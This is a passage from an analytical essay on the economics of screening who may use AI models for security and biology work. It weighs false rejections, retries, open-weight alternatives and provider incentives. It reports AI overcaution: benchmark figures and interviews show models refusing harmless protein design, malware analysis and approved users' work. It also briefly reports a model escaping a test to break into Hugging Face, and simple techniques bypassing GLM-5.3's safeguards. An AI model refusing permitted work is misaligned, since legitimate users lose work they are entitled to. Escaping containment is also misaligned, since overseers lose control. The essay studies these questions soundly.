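Third-party registries make an attacker deceive the registry as well as the provider. If the provider checks the entry on the registry's own site, a forged certificate is useless. But the provider then relies on the registry's own screening. If an official-looking professional body admits anyone who pays $100, checking its membership list adds only $100 to the mimicry cost.

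The strongest evidence of honest intent may be that an applicant has something to lose. Suppose an honest testing firm is worth $5 million, and misuse would have a 10% chance of being discovered and destroying the firm. By helping with an attack, its owners would lose $500,000 on average. At the same odds, the owners of a front company that cost $60,000 would lose only $6,000. AI does little to narrow that gap, because using it to make a convincing website doesn't give the front company a valuable business to lose.

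## Legitimate users who are refused, delayed or put off

Any requirement strict enough to stop attackers also stops some honest people, such as independent testers and new firms without the records a provider asks for. Other honest people would qualify but are refused by mistake, wait too long for a decision, or give up because the provider asks for more than they are willing to give. How much a provider learns about these losses depends on how they happen.

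| What happens to an honest user | What the provider can count |
|---|---|
| The provider refuses the application | Refusals, though not how many were mistaken |
| The model blocks a request although the user has approval | Blocks and complaints |
| The decision or the answer comes too late | Length of the review, but not what the wait cost |
| The provider withdraws access by mistake | Only the mistakes it discovers or users report |
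| The user never applies | At most, unfinished forms |

Refusals and blocks leave records in the provider's systems, so staff can check a sample and estimate how many were wrong. They can't estimate in the same way how many legitimate users read the requirements and closed the page, because those users leave no record to sample.

### Blocked after approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that approved users still meet refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic warned in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applications and to block some legitimate work by approved users. It still gives the warning about blocked work for its new tiers. OpenAI tells Daybreak members that its systems may block, slow or reroute a request, and that the model may also decline, for example because a request is too ambiguous. Neither company says how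 often this happens.

On 23 July 2026, TechCrunch published security researchers' accounts of these restrictions. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (Begeek, 2026) and *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) cover the same accounts in French and Russian. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the programmes for verified users. According to Antipov, the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one another day and a refusal on a third.

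Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because the flaw may be impossible to reach in practice.

The restrictions mattered less to some other researchers. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, called the verified programmes infantilising, but his team prefers local models for finding and exploiting flaws anyway, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and might leak from a cloud service. More lenient screening would not move that work to cloud models. Giuseppe Cali uses AI only to understand code and build supporting tools. By contrast, an anonymous researcher at a maker of smartphone components, who was outside Anthropic's programme, found the models almost useless once they detected security work.

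These accounts come from people a journalist chose to interview, several of whom do the offensive work that safeguards restrict most. They are good evidence that verified professionals are refused inconsistently, but they can't show how often this happens. They also predate the tiers Anthropic introduced in October.

### What the benchmarks measure

Four tests published in 2026 give refusal rates for legitimate work, though none reports results for verified accounts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found an overall rate of 12.2%, with large differences between tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none to analyse logs. They also refused more often when users said the work was authorised (21.8%, against 11.6% otherwise). When that statement was removed from the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement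 probably caused much of the difference. The models date from 2024, and the test counts vague answers as refusals, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target protein. When the target was an ordinary human protein, the models refused 20.0% of the time, ranging from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of these harmless requests, up from 32.9% for Opus 4.5. Both versions refused every request about the most sensitive targets, so the newer model's extra refusals brought no gain there. Grok 4.20 was much more selective, refusing 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the most sensitive ones.

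*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a data file that encodes a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the published research and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had examined the data. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the research tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Many of these tasks contain alarming vocabulary, so ordinary biologists should be refused less often than these rates suggest.

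Refusals were less common in *BioTIER*, where most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of 144 harmless biology questions. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the questions it refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. It answered a much larger share than in *RefusalBench*, probably because *BioTIER* mainly uses short conceptual questions while *RefusalBench* uses requests for design procedures. A protein engineer might therefore be refused far more often than a student.

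Long agent jobs are also more likely to be interrupted by mistaken refusals, because a block at any step can stop the whole job. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of a mistaken block, the job has a 33% chance of failing.

Researchers would have to run tests like these from verified accounts to measure false rejections among approved users. The correct response to some questions would change, because *BioTIER* counts refusing its 149 questions on dual-use research as correct for the public but recommends answering them for verified researchers.

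### Waiting for access and losing it

Refusals do the most harm when a defender has no time to find an alternative. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the break-in, and switching to an open-weight model delayed the company's response. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise to switch at short notice, and advises them to measure how often their models refuse.

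The loss from waiting for access varies far more than the length of the wait. If access is worth $500 a year to a tester and the benefit comes evenly, a two-week review costs the tester about $19. A team with an intruder in its network today may lose the entire benefit during the same review. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. An October version of its rules set a target of seven business days, and the company now aims for two days for its lowest tier. Faster review for emergencies would help, but attackers would claim emergencies too. Defenders who expect to need access are safer applying in advance.

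Users can also lose access after being approved. Some time before September 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. "This was our error," it told them. The notice doesn't make clear whether the error was approving these people or removing them. OpenAI asked the users it had emailed to reapply under the current rules, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access or say how many people the fault had affected.

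A withdrawal can do more damage than a refusal because users have already built their work around the model. The largest in 2026 came from the government's June order, which cut off every Fable 5 user for about 19 days. Alex Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that it had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

### People who never apply

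techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a software engineer's account of asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product the engineer was building. It found one that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer read Anthropic's requirements for verified access and objected to the wait, the data retention, the request for a passport or other ID, and the possibility of refusal at the end of it all.

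Fear of the provider can have a similar effect. After an unexplained failure, one user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, worried that asking anything about security might lead to a ban. Another got a refund and switched to something else. Neither would appear in a count of blocked requests afterwards.

Some users who want to apply for verification cannot. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor reported that most requests failed. Anthropic's form sent the developer back to Cursor, which replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

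If 30% of the 99,900 honest users in the worked example were put off applying, while all 100 attackers still applied, the malicious share of applicants would rise from 0.1% to 0.14%. The provider would still refuse 5% of honest applicants and might report that as its false rejection rate, but 33.5% of honest users would lack access. Welfare would fall from $44.95 million to $30.87 million, less than $1 million above open access. If more than about 32% of honest users were put off, open access would produce more welfare.

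This assumes that the people who don't apply would have created as much value as those who do, which probably overstates the loss. Suppose instead that honest users' own benefit from access is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 and that applying costs each of them $50. The 5% who don't apply lose only $25 each on average, because access was worth less than $50 to them. The other 95% pay the full $50, so they bear nearly all the burden. The loss from people not applying becomes serious when they would have helped others, for example by repairing software that millions use, or when they overestimate how hard it is to apply.

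### When a hurdle sorts applicants well

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that, in programmes for the poor, a hurdle can sort people even if it produces no evidence about them. Forms and queues waste time, but people who could earn a lot in that time are the most likely to stay away, so more of the benefit reaches those who need it. Kleven and Kopczuk (2011) pointed out that more rigorous checks also make applying more complicated. They counted eligible people who never apply as falsely rejected, an error that a programme has to weigh against admitting more ineligible people.

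Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, tested an application requirement for Indonesia's conditional cash transfer programme in an experiment covering 400 villages. In some villages, an interviewer visited households, estimated their wealth from their assets and automatically enrolled those who qualified. In others, only people who applied went through the same asset test. According to Roving Bandit (2012), a blog that summarised an early version of the paper, beneficiaries in the villages that required applications consumed 13% less per person than those in the villages with automatic enrolment, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive benefits. Making people travel further to apply did not improve the results.

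Alatas and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better-off people who didn't apply because they expected to fail the asset test. Requiring a small effort to apply worked because an informative check followed.

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found the opposite for US disability benefits when the government closed local offices that helped people apply. The timing of the closures was effectively random, so areas whose offices closed later served as a comparison group. Applications from areas around the closed offices fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The effects were largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions.

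Each postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals per quarter. If the closures changed only who applied, about 79% of the people they discouraged would have qualified, compared with roughly half of all applicants before the closures. But some of the lost approvals may have come from people who still applied and, without help, submitted poor applications. Crowding at neighbouring offices appeared to matter more than the extra travel.

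In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that hurdles in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model can screen out either less needy or more needy people. A hurdle that takes time deters people who earn a lot, while one that is hard to understand deters people who struggle with forms, who may be the most in need.

For AI access, the Indonesian result is a reason to use a short application followed by a check that attackers expect to fail. The American result is a reason to avoid backlogs and complicated instructions. But neither programme had to keep out people who could make a fortune from a successful application. A hurdle for AI access with no good check behind it will mostly exclude honest people, as a flat fee would.

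### Who bears the loss

Independent researchers and small firms are refused, delayed or put off most often, partly because tier rules and fixed costs favour larger organisations. These smaller users also get less help when something goes wrong. OpenAI directs organisations with problems to their account teams, whereas individuals who fail verification must go to support staff, who cannot override or explain the result. If a bank is refused access, it can hire an approved testing firm, but an independent tester may lose clients to such firms.

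Organisations outside the United States can be refused for reasons that better evidence wouldn't change. In October, Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone might divert the capabilities, and the risk that access "could be compelled". It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest testing firm can't change its country's laws, so its location is what Spence calls an index.

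Refusing such a firm may still be right. Suppose the firm is certainly honest and its access would create $500 of value, but there is a 1% chance that the authorities will seize the access and do $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2,000, which exceeds the value. The welfare formula omits this case because it assumes that only malicious users cause harm. But if the provider applied the 1% to a whole country without evidence, it would again be screening by nationality and would refuse many firms that posed no such risk.

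### What remedies cost in security

Anthropic used to offer a form for appealing a mistaken refusal or block. It now recommends that refused applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI's notice on Daybreak allowed neither retries nor appeals. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported failing verification even though the outside company's identity check had succeeded, and support could not say why.

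A second attempt helps both honest users and attackers. Suppose the provider in the worked example lets everyone it refuses apply again, each attempt costs $5, and each decision is independent of the last.

| Attempts allowed | Honest users refused | Attackers refused | Welfare if h = $200,000 | Welfare if h = $2 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | $44.95m | $26.95m |
| 2 | 0.25% | 81% | $45.50m | $11.30m |
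| 3 | 0.01% | 73% | $44.00m | −$4.78m |

With the smaller harm, one retry is worthwhile but a second is not. With the larger harm, even one retry costs more than $15 million. Treating attempts as independent is reasonable for a blurry photograph, which an honest user can retake, but it overstates the chance that a forged certificate will pass on a retry, because a competent reviewer should reject it every time. A provider can therefore allow free retries after technical failures but ask for new evidence after a substantive refusal. It also needs to keep a record of earlier applications.

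In an appeal, unlike a retry, a person reconsiders the original decision. This takes staff time and, as the earlier arithmetic on second reviews showed, is worthwhile only if reviewers rarely clear real attackers. The reviewer should have evidence that the first screen lacked, such as a call to the client who authorised a test, because an appeal decided on the same evidence is little more than a retry.

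Explaining refusals would save honest applicants a lot of guesswork, but it can also show attackers what to fix. Some explanations reveal almost nothing useful to attackers. Anthropic advises applicants to check that they used the right account and chose the right kind of verification, and a provider could safely add that a document was illegible or a link was broken. Telling a front company that its client reference looked false would help an attacker much more.

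Provisional access reduces what honest users lose while they wait. The lower tier that Anthropic grants during a review adds little risk, because the applicant already qualifies for it. Giving access before any check would be riskier, because an honest user benefits gradually while an attacker may do all the damage on the first day. Two weeks of access are worth about $19 to an honest user, but if one applicant in 1,000 is malicious and would do $50,000 of harm, the expected harm is $50 per applicant.

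The balance is different when a member loses access through the provider's fault. A member with a year of unremarkable use is much less likely to be malicious than a new applicant, and an interruption may do more harm than a late start. A provider could let such members keep their access briefly while they verify again, and immediately suspend only accounts with other signs of misuse. The security risk is that any attacker who had behaved well for a year would get a few extra days of access.

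## When users can turn to an unscreened model

When a provider refuses a security tester or a thief, either can download an open-weight model and carry on. A refusal therefore takes away only what the provider's model adds to the user's outside option, meaning whatever they can do without that model. The original welfare formula leaves out such alternatives.

### Value and harm beyond the outside option

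Let v₀ be the value that an honest user still creates after a refusal, and h₀ the harm that a malicious user still does. The screen is then better than open access when

πδ(h − h₀) > (1 − π)α(v − v₀) + c.

As open-weight models improve, both differences shrink, while the screening cost, c, stays the same. The table shows this for the worked example, with 100,000 applicants, $200,000 of harm per attacker and $0.5 million of screening costs.

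| Value honest users keep | Harm attackers can still do | Harm prevented | Honest value lost | Gain from screening |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | $18.00m | $2.50m | $15.00m |
| 90% | 90% | $1.80m | $0.25m | $1.05m |
| 98% | 98% | $0.36m | $0.05m | −$0.19m |
| 95% | 50% | $9.00m | $0.12m | $8.38m |
| 50% | 95% | $0.90m | $1.25m | −$0.85m |

If the unscreened model serves both groups equally well, this screen, which costs $5 per applicant, is worthwhile until that model gives them about 97% of what the hosted model would have. If the screen cost $50 per applicant, it would stop being worthwhile at about 68%.

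Whether attackers or honest users can switch more easily matters even more. If attackers who switch keep 95% of the screened model's usefulness and honest users keep only 50%, the screen does more harm than good, even before counting its running costs. The admission threshold then rises from 0.25% to about 2.4%, so the provider should accept many applicants it would otherwise refuse. If the shares are reversed, the threshold falls to 0.025%.

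Switching isn't always easier for legitimate users or for malicious ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load. Users can avoid needing that much memory by paying Moonshot to run the model, but a security tester's contract may forbid sending a client's unrepaired flaws to another company, a restriction thieves don't face. But a petty fraudster may lack the skill to set up any model privately, while an established security team can prepare one in advance. Hugging Face lost time because it had to switch models during a break-in.

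An unscreened alternative also reduces what attackers will pay to pass as honest users. The extortion gang in the earlier example valued access at $50,000 but would have had to spend $60,000 on its disguise, twelve times what the two-person testing firm spent on its application. If an open-weight model gave the gang 90% of what it wanted, the gang would pay at most $5,000 for the remaining 10%. If the 12-to-1 ratio held, the provider could relax the requirement until it cost the gang $5,400 and the firm $450, and still deter the gang. The provider might have to relax it, because honest firms also gain less from applying when they have an alternative. The two-person firm valued access at $6,000, so an alternative half as good would reduce its gain from access to $3,000, and it would no longer spend $5,000 to apply.

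### How far open-weight models trail

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the best hosted models were about as capable as an open-weight model is now. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

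AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested whether Kimi K3 and other models could exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models, with their safeguards off, averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The US models reached the most severe level of exploit on 20 of the flaws, while the Chinese models reached it on none.

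Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and was much closer on some tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. But it completed only 3 of 13 longer attack scenarios set by Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, estimated a lag of about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag using an index that combines several tests. A lag of four to seven months fits all these results reasonably well.

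A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both of the newer OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An attacker who needs to break into such a network would gain a great deal from the newest hosted model, but one who sends fraudulent emails or exploits old, unpatched flaws may gain almost nothing. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper models below the frontier, and AISI's prices help explain why. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model in AISI's first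 comparison.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. That makes it a fairly good alternative for a biologist whom another model has refused, but a high score on such tasks doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do without a laboratory, materials and practical skill. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

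### Which models attackers choose

Nobody knows how attackers divide their work between hosted and open-weight models. The known cases probably overstate the share of hosted models, because providers can find misuse in their own records but cannot see how people use models on private computers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), for example, cites a largely automated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025. Britain's cyber security agency noted that some attackers buy access from illegal resellers, which suggests that hosted models offer them something open-weight models do not, even if only convenience.

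Screening may also slow the development of unscreened models. A White House adviser has accused Kimi K3's makers of training it on Claude's answers. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for exploits, so a developer copying Claude would collect few examples of exploits. This could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on exploits. If so, refusing such requests reduces h₀ as well as direct harm. But GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos on one exploit test within weeks of Kimi K3's release, so either any delay was short or Z.ai found another way to teach the skill.

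### Falling costs and growing enforcement

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) offers a general framework for controls that weaken as alternatives improve. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall once someone has demonstrated the capability, because hardware gets better, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, including ones whom the authorities don't trust with it. As the gap grows between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate, enforcement costs more, so controls can weaken even if policy doesn't change.

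Sytsma concludes that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions appear to be that acquisition becomes cheap enough for many untrusted actors to want the capability, that their number exceeds what the authorities will tolerate, and that stopping the excess costs more than the authorities can sustain. Sytsma's recommended measures act on the costs of acquisition and enforcement.

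Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 untrusted actors can afford a capability today, that the authorities tolerate them, and that the number who can afford it doubles every year as costs halve. Stopping each additional actor costs $1 million a year, and the authorities can spend $50 million a year. The cost exceeds their budget after about 2.6 years. An export control that doubled the cost of acquisition would delay that point by exactly one year. If the authorities instead built a monitoring system that cost a fixed $20 million a year plus $100,000 per additional actor, they could stay within budget for nearly five years.

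This is why Sytsma favours enforcement whose costs grow slowly with the number of actors. Export controls and rules for cloud services mainly affect actors for whom the capability's value is close to its cost, so they may have little effect on a rich state. Screening by AI companies has the same limitation, and it also can't raise an attacker's cost of getting a capability above the cost of the cheapest equivalent open-weight model.

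Sytsma recommends using the time gained to protect whatever else an attacker needs. In biology, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can continue even after anyone can download the model. Computer crime has fewer inputs that can be controlled this way, because the attacker's other needs are mostly software and an internet connection. The time there is best spent repairing the flaws that attackers would exploit.

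### How long defenders should have the model first

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. During a defensive window, only the bank has the AI model, so it can remove flaws before the attacker starts looking. But the window also delays access for everyone else who could use the model. The best policy may be to release the model at once, release it in stages or withhold it, depending on the size of these effects.

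A simple example, separate from Gans's equations, shows the trade-off. Suppose the bank's software has 100 flaws, and each flaw that remains when the attacker gets the model causes $200,000 of expected harm. If the bank repairs half of the remaining flaws each month, the first month of a window prevents $10 million of harm, the second $5 million and the third $2.5 million. The window should last until another month of delay would prevent less harm than it causes other users.

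| Cost to others of each month's delay | Best window if the bank repairs 50% of remaining flaws a month | Best window if it repairs 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.5m | 5 months | 2 months |
| $4m | 2 months | 1 month |
| $12m | None: release at once | 1 month |

A long window is best when repairs are slow but effective and few other people need the model. A short one is best when the bank makes most of its repairs early or when waiting does a lot of harm. Immediate release is best when even the first month of waiting does more harm than it prevents.

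Withholding the model is best when release would do more harm than wider access is worth, no matter how long defenders have to prepare. If 30 of the flaws were in old equipment that the bank couldn't repair, release would cause at least $6 million of harm however long it was delayed, so the developer should withhold the model if the total value of wider access was less than $6 million.

Gans also finds that when better AI makes searching more productive, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations, but the window does not necessarily become longer. In the last column of the example, faster repairs justify a window where there was none before and shorten the windows that were already worthwhile.

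The bank also needs a reason to use its time well, and in Gans's model liability for the harm of a breach provides it. Full liability isn't always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, and the bank may then spend more on defence than the reduction in harm is worth. The best level of liability is at least as high for a longer window as for a shorter one, because the bank can work while the attacker is still shut out.

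Real windows have varied widely in length. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the slower repair rate in the example, 71 of the 100 flaws would remain after two weeks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its partners several months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

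A window that ends when a company publishes its repair is too short, because users must still install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could cheaply work out the flaw from a published repair and attack people who had not yet received the update. Gans's bank can repair its own software immediately, but a company whose software runs on millions of other people's computers has to allow for the time those people take to update.

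### Whether the time is worth its price

Critics can object that screening only postpones harm, even if it works for a few months. Suppose the applications in the worked example arrive evenly over a year, and an equally capable open-weight model comes out after five months. Until then, the screen stops attackers who would have done $7.5 million of harm, at a cost of $1.25 million in lost honest use and running expenses. If those attackers wait and then do the same harm with the open-weight model, the $1.25 million only delays the harm. For the screen to be worthwhile, repairs and other defences completed in the meantime would have to prevent about 17% of the postponed harm.

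That requirement is fairly easy to meet, but meeting it is not automatic. A software company that repairs its main products in three months will meet it easily. A hospital that installs no updates will be as exposed at the end of the five months as at the start, so its patients will gain only the delay.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay was very valuable even for Mythos, the clearest case for restriction. Lambert had argued that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have accelerated existing risks without causing a disaster, since little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A criminal who finds a flaw must still complete other steps of an attack, such as getting victims to a malicious website. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October made Lambert more nervous about this judgement, but Lambert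 still holds most of it.

GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By August, defenders had had months to use Mythos, so the calm could mean either that their early access worked or that it was unnecessary. October's disclosures are just as hard to interpret, because each one reveals a flaw that an attacker might have used, but often also means that someone is fixing that flaw.

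Supporters of screening also value the records that hosted models produce, which investigators lose when an attacker moves to a private computer. This is a better argument for monitoring than for refusal. Suppose an attacker would do $100,000 of harm with an open-weight model and $200,000 with a hosted one. If the provider admits the attacker, catches the misuse early and only closes the account, the attacker can switch and still do $100,000 of harm, so admission is no better than refusal. If catching the misuse leads to an arrest that prevents all the harm, admission is better when the provider catches more than half of such attackers, a rate few providers could count on.

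Hosted models' lead over open-weight models may be the strongest reason to keep screening, because each new hosted model can renew it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November, gave trusted defenders a more capable security model about three months after GLM-5.3 appeared. But a renewed lead justifies restricting only what the new model adds. Anthropic partly followed this approach in September, when it opened vulnerability-finding to the public but kept exploits restricted. The case for screening testers before a hosted model will write a given kind of exploit also weakens as open-weight models become able to write it reliably.

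## Who decides how strict the screen is

So far, the best screen has meant the one that is best for society. But the provider usually chooses the screen, and its gains and losses differ from society's. It loses revenue when it refuses a customer, pays for reviews, and suffers if the public links it to an attack. Since it bears only part of the harm and keeps only part of the value, it may choose a screen that is too lax or too strict.

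### When the provider errs in each direction

Suppose a provider earns a margin m from every user it admits, honest or malicious, and loses L in lawsuits, fines and reputation for each malicious one. If an applicant's chance of being malicious is q, admission earns m − qL on average. The provider therefore admits the applicant when

q < m/L.

Society's threshold is v/(v + h). The provider is too lax if L is below m(1 + h/v) and too strict if L is above it. When h is much larger than v, the provider is too lax if the share of the harm it pays for is smaller than the share of the value it keeps, and too strict if it is larger.

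In the worked example, an honest user creates $500 of value. If the provider keeps $15 of that, or 3%, it applies the right threshold when it pays about 3% of the $200,000 of harm that each attacker causes, or $6,000. The table shows the provider's most profitable policy when it pays other amounts per attacker, assuming it can choose any of the six settings from the earlier table and pays the whole $5 screening cost itself.

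| Share of the harm the provider pays | Most profitable policy | Welfare |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1% | No screen | $29.95m |
| 3.5% | Refuse 1% of honest applicants | $45.95m |
| 10% | Refuse 5% | $44.95m |
| 50% | Refuse 20% | $38.26m |
| 100% | Close the model | $0 |

Making the provider pay for all the harm is the worst policy in the table. Even at the strictest setting, the provider would lose about $0.5 million, because it would earn about $1.2 million from honest users but pay $1.2 million for harm done by the 6 attackers it missed and $0.5 million for screening. It would probably raise its price before closing, but that would drive away some honest users.

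A provider that pays for 3.5% of the harm chooses the right setting but has little reason to build a better screen. If $1 million of research could raise detection from 85% to 95% with no extra false rejections, the research would prevent $2 million of harm but save the provider only about $70,000.

The provider has just as little reason to correct its mistakes. The second review described earlier cost $0.5 million and recovered $2.0 million of value, of which the provider would earn only about $60,000.

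L also depends on what the public finds out. A large attack that investigators trace to a model could badly damage its developer, while a thousand small frauds might never make the news. A developer may therefore be too strict about exploits and too lax about fraud.

### When customers choose whether to be honest

Obidzinski and Verdier (2026), in *Regulation of Selection Technologies*, study a firm that chooses both its price and its screen, and whose customers choose whether to obey the law. Their main example is a bank that risks penalties if it serves criminals.

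In the model, a monopolist sells a superior service at price p, while competitors offer a free basic one and screen nobody. Each person has a legal income y and could gain a further amount b, which varies by person, by breaking the law. Someone with income y values the basic service at y and the superior one at (1 + g)y. Lawbreakers have more income, so they will pay more for the superior service.

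The firm sets its price and the quality of its screen. The screen's quality determines the false rejection rate, α, and the detection rate, δ. People see both choices, then decide whether to obey the law and which service to apply for. Anyone the firm refuses gets the basic service. The firm also reports the lawbreakers it catches, who pay a fine, φ.

An honest applicant expects y + (1 − α)(gy − p), while someone who breaks the law and uses the basic service gets y + b. People therefore obey the law and apply for the superior service when

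b < (1 − α)(gy − p).

A lawbreaker applies for the superior service when

g(y + b) − p > φδ/(1 − δ).

The left side is what the lawbreaker gains if the firm lets them in. The right side is the fine times the probability of getting caught.

Suppose y is $1,000, g is 0.5, the price is $200, the fine is $150, and the firm refuses 5% of honest applicants and 80% of lawbreakers. People who could gain less than $285 from crime stay honest. Those who could gain between $285 and $600 break the law and settle for the basic service. Those who could gain more than $600 break the law and try for the superior service. If b is evenly spread between $0 and $1,000, 28.5% of people are honest.

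Screening errors change these proportions. If the firm refused 20% of honest applicants, only 24% of people would stay honest, because being honest would get them the better service less often. If it caught 85% of lawbreakers instead of 80%, none of them would apply.

The firm has three strategies. It can charge more than $500, which no honest person will pay, and sell to lawbreakers without screening them. It can set a price and a screen that together keep every lawbreaker from applying, which Obidzinski and Verdier call de-risking. Or it can serve honest people along with the lawbreakers its screen misses, which they call imperfect blocking.

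A firm's most profitable screening policy may not be the best one for society. A better screen costs more to run and changes both who applies and how many applicants the firm refuses. The firm judges these effects by its profit, and ignores the damage that lawbreakers do unless a penalty makes it pay. It may shut out every lawbreaker when society would be better off if it let in a few and served more of the honest customers. It may also sell without screening when society would be better off with lawbreakers shut out.

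### How penalties can hurt honest customers

A regulator could fine the firm for each lawbreaker it admits. The firm can admit fewer lawbreakers by improving its screen or by raising its price. Obidzinski and Verdier show that if a better screen makes a price rise less profitable, a larger penalty leads to a higher price and a worse screen. If a better screen makes a price rise more profitable, the effect of a larger penalty is ambiguous, and sometimes both the price and the quality of the screen go up.

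In the example above, the superior service is worth $285 to an honest applicant after allowing for the price and the risk of refusal. If a penalty led the firm to charge $230 and refuse 10% of honest applicants, this value would fall to $243, and fewer people would find honesty worthwhile. But a penalty can help honest customers if it greatly reduces false rejections and barely changes the price.

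In one of Obidzinski and Verdier's simulations, the firm serves both honest people and lawbreakers when the penalty is low, and shuts out lawbreakers when it is higher. At the highest penalties, the firm sells only to lawbreakers, because it passes the penalty on through a higher price that honest people won't pay.

A regulator who wants imperfect blocking may therefore need at least two instruments. The penalty must be high enough to make selling without a screen unprofitable. But the penalty also reduces the profit from imperfect blocking and leaves the profit from de-risking unchanged, since a firm with no lawbreakers among its customers pays no penalty. So sometimes no penalty makes imperfect blocking the most profitable strategy.

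Obidzinski and Verdier compare several measures that could be added to the penalty, using a numerical example where the penalty alone fails. Lowering the fine on lawbreakers produces imperfect blocking and raises welfare, but honest customers pay more. Penalizing the firm for refusing honest customers doesn't help, because it cuts the firm's profit and may drive it out of the market. A price cap works better and leads more honest people to buy the service.

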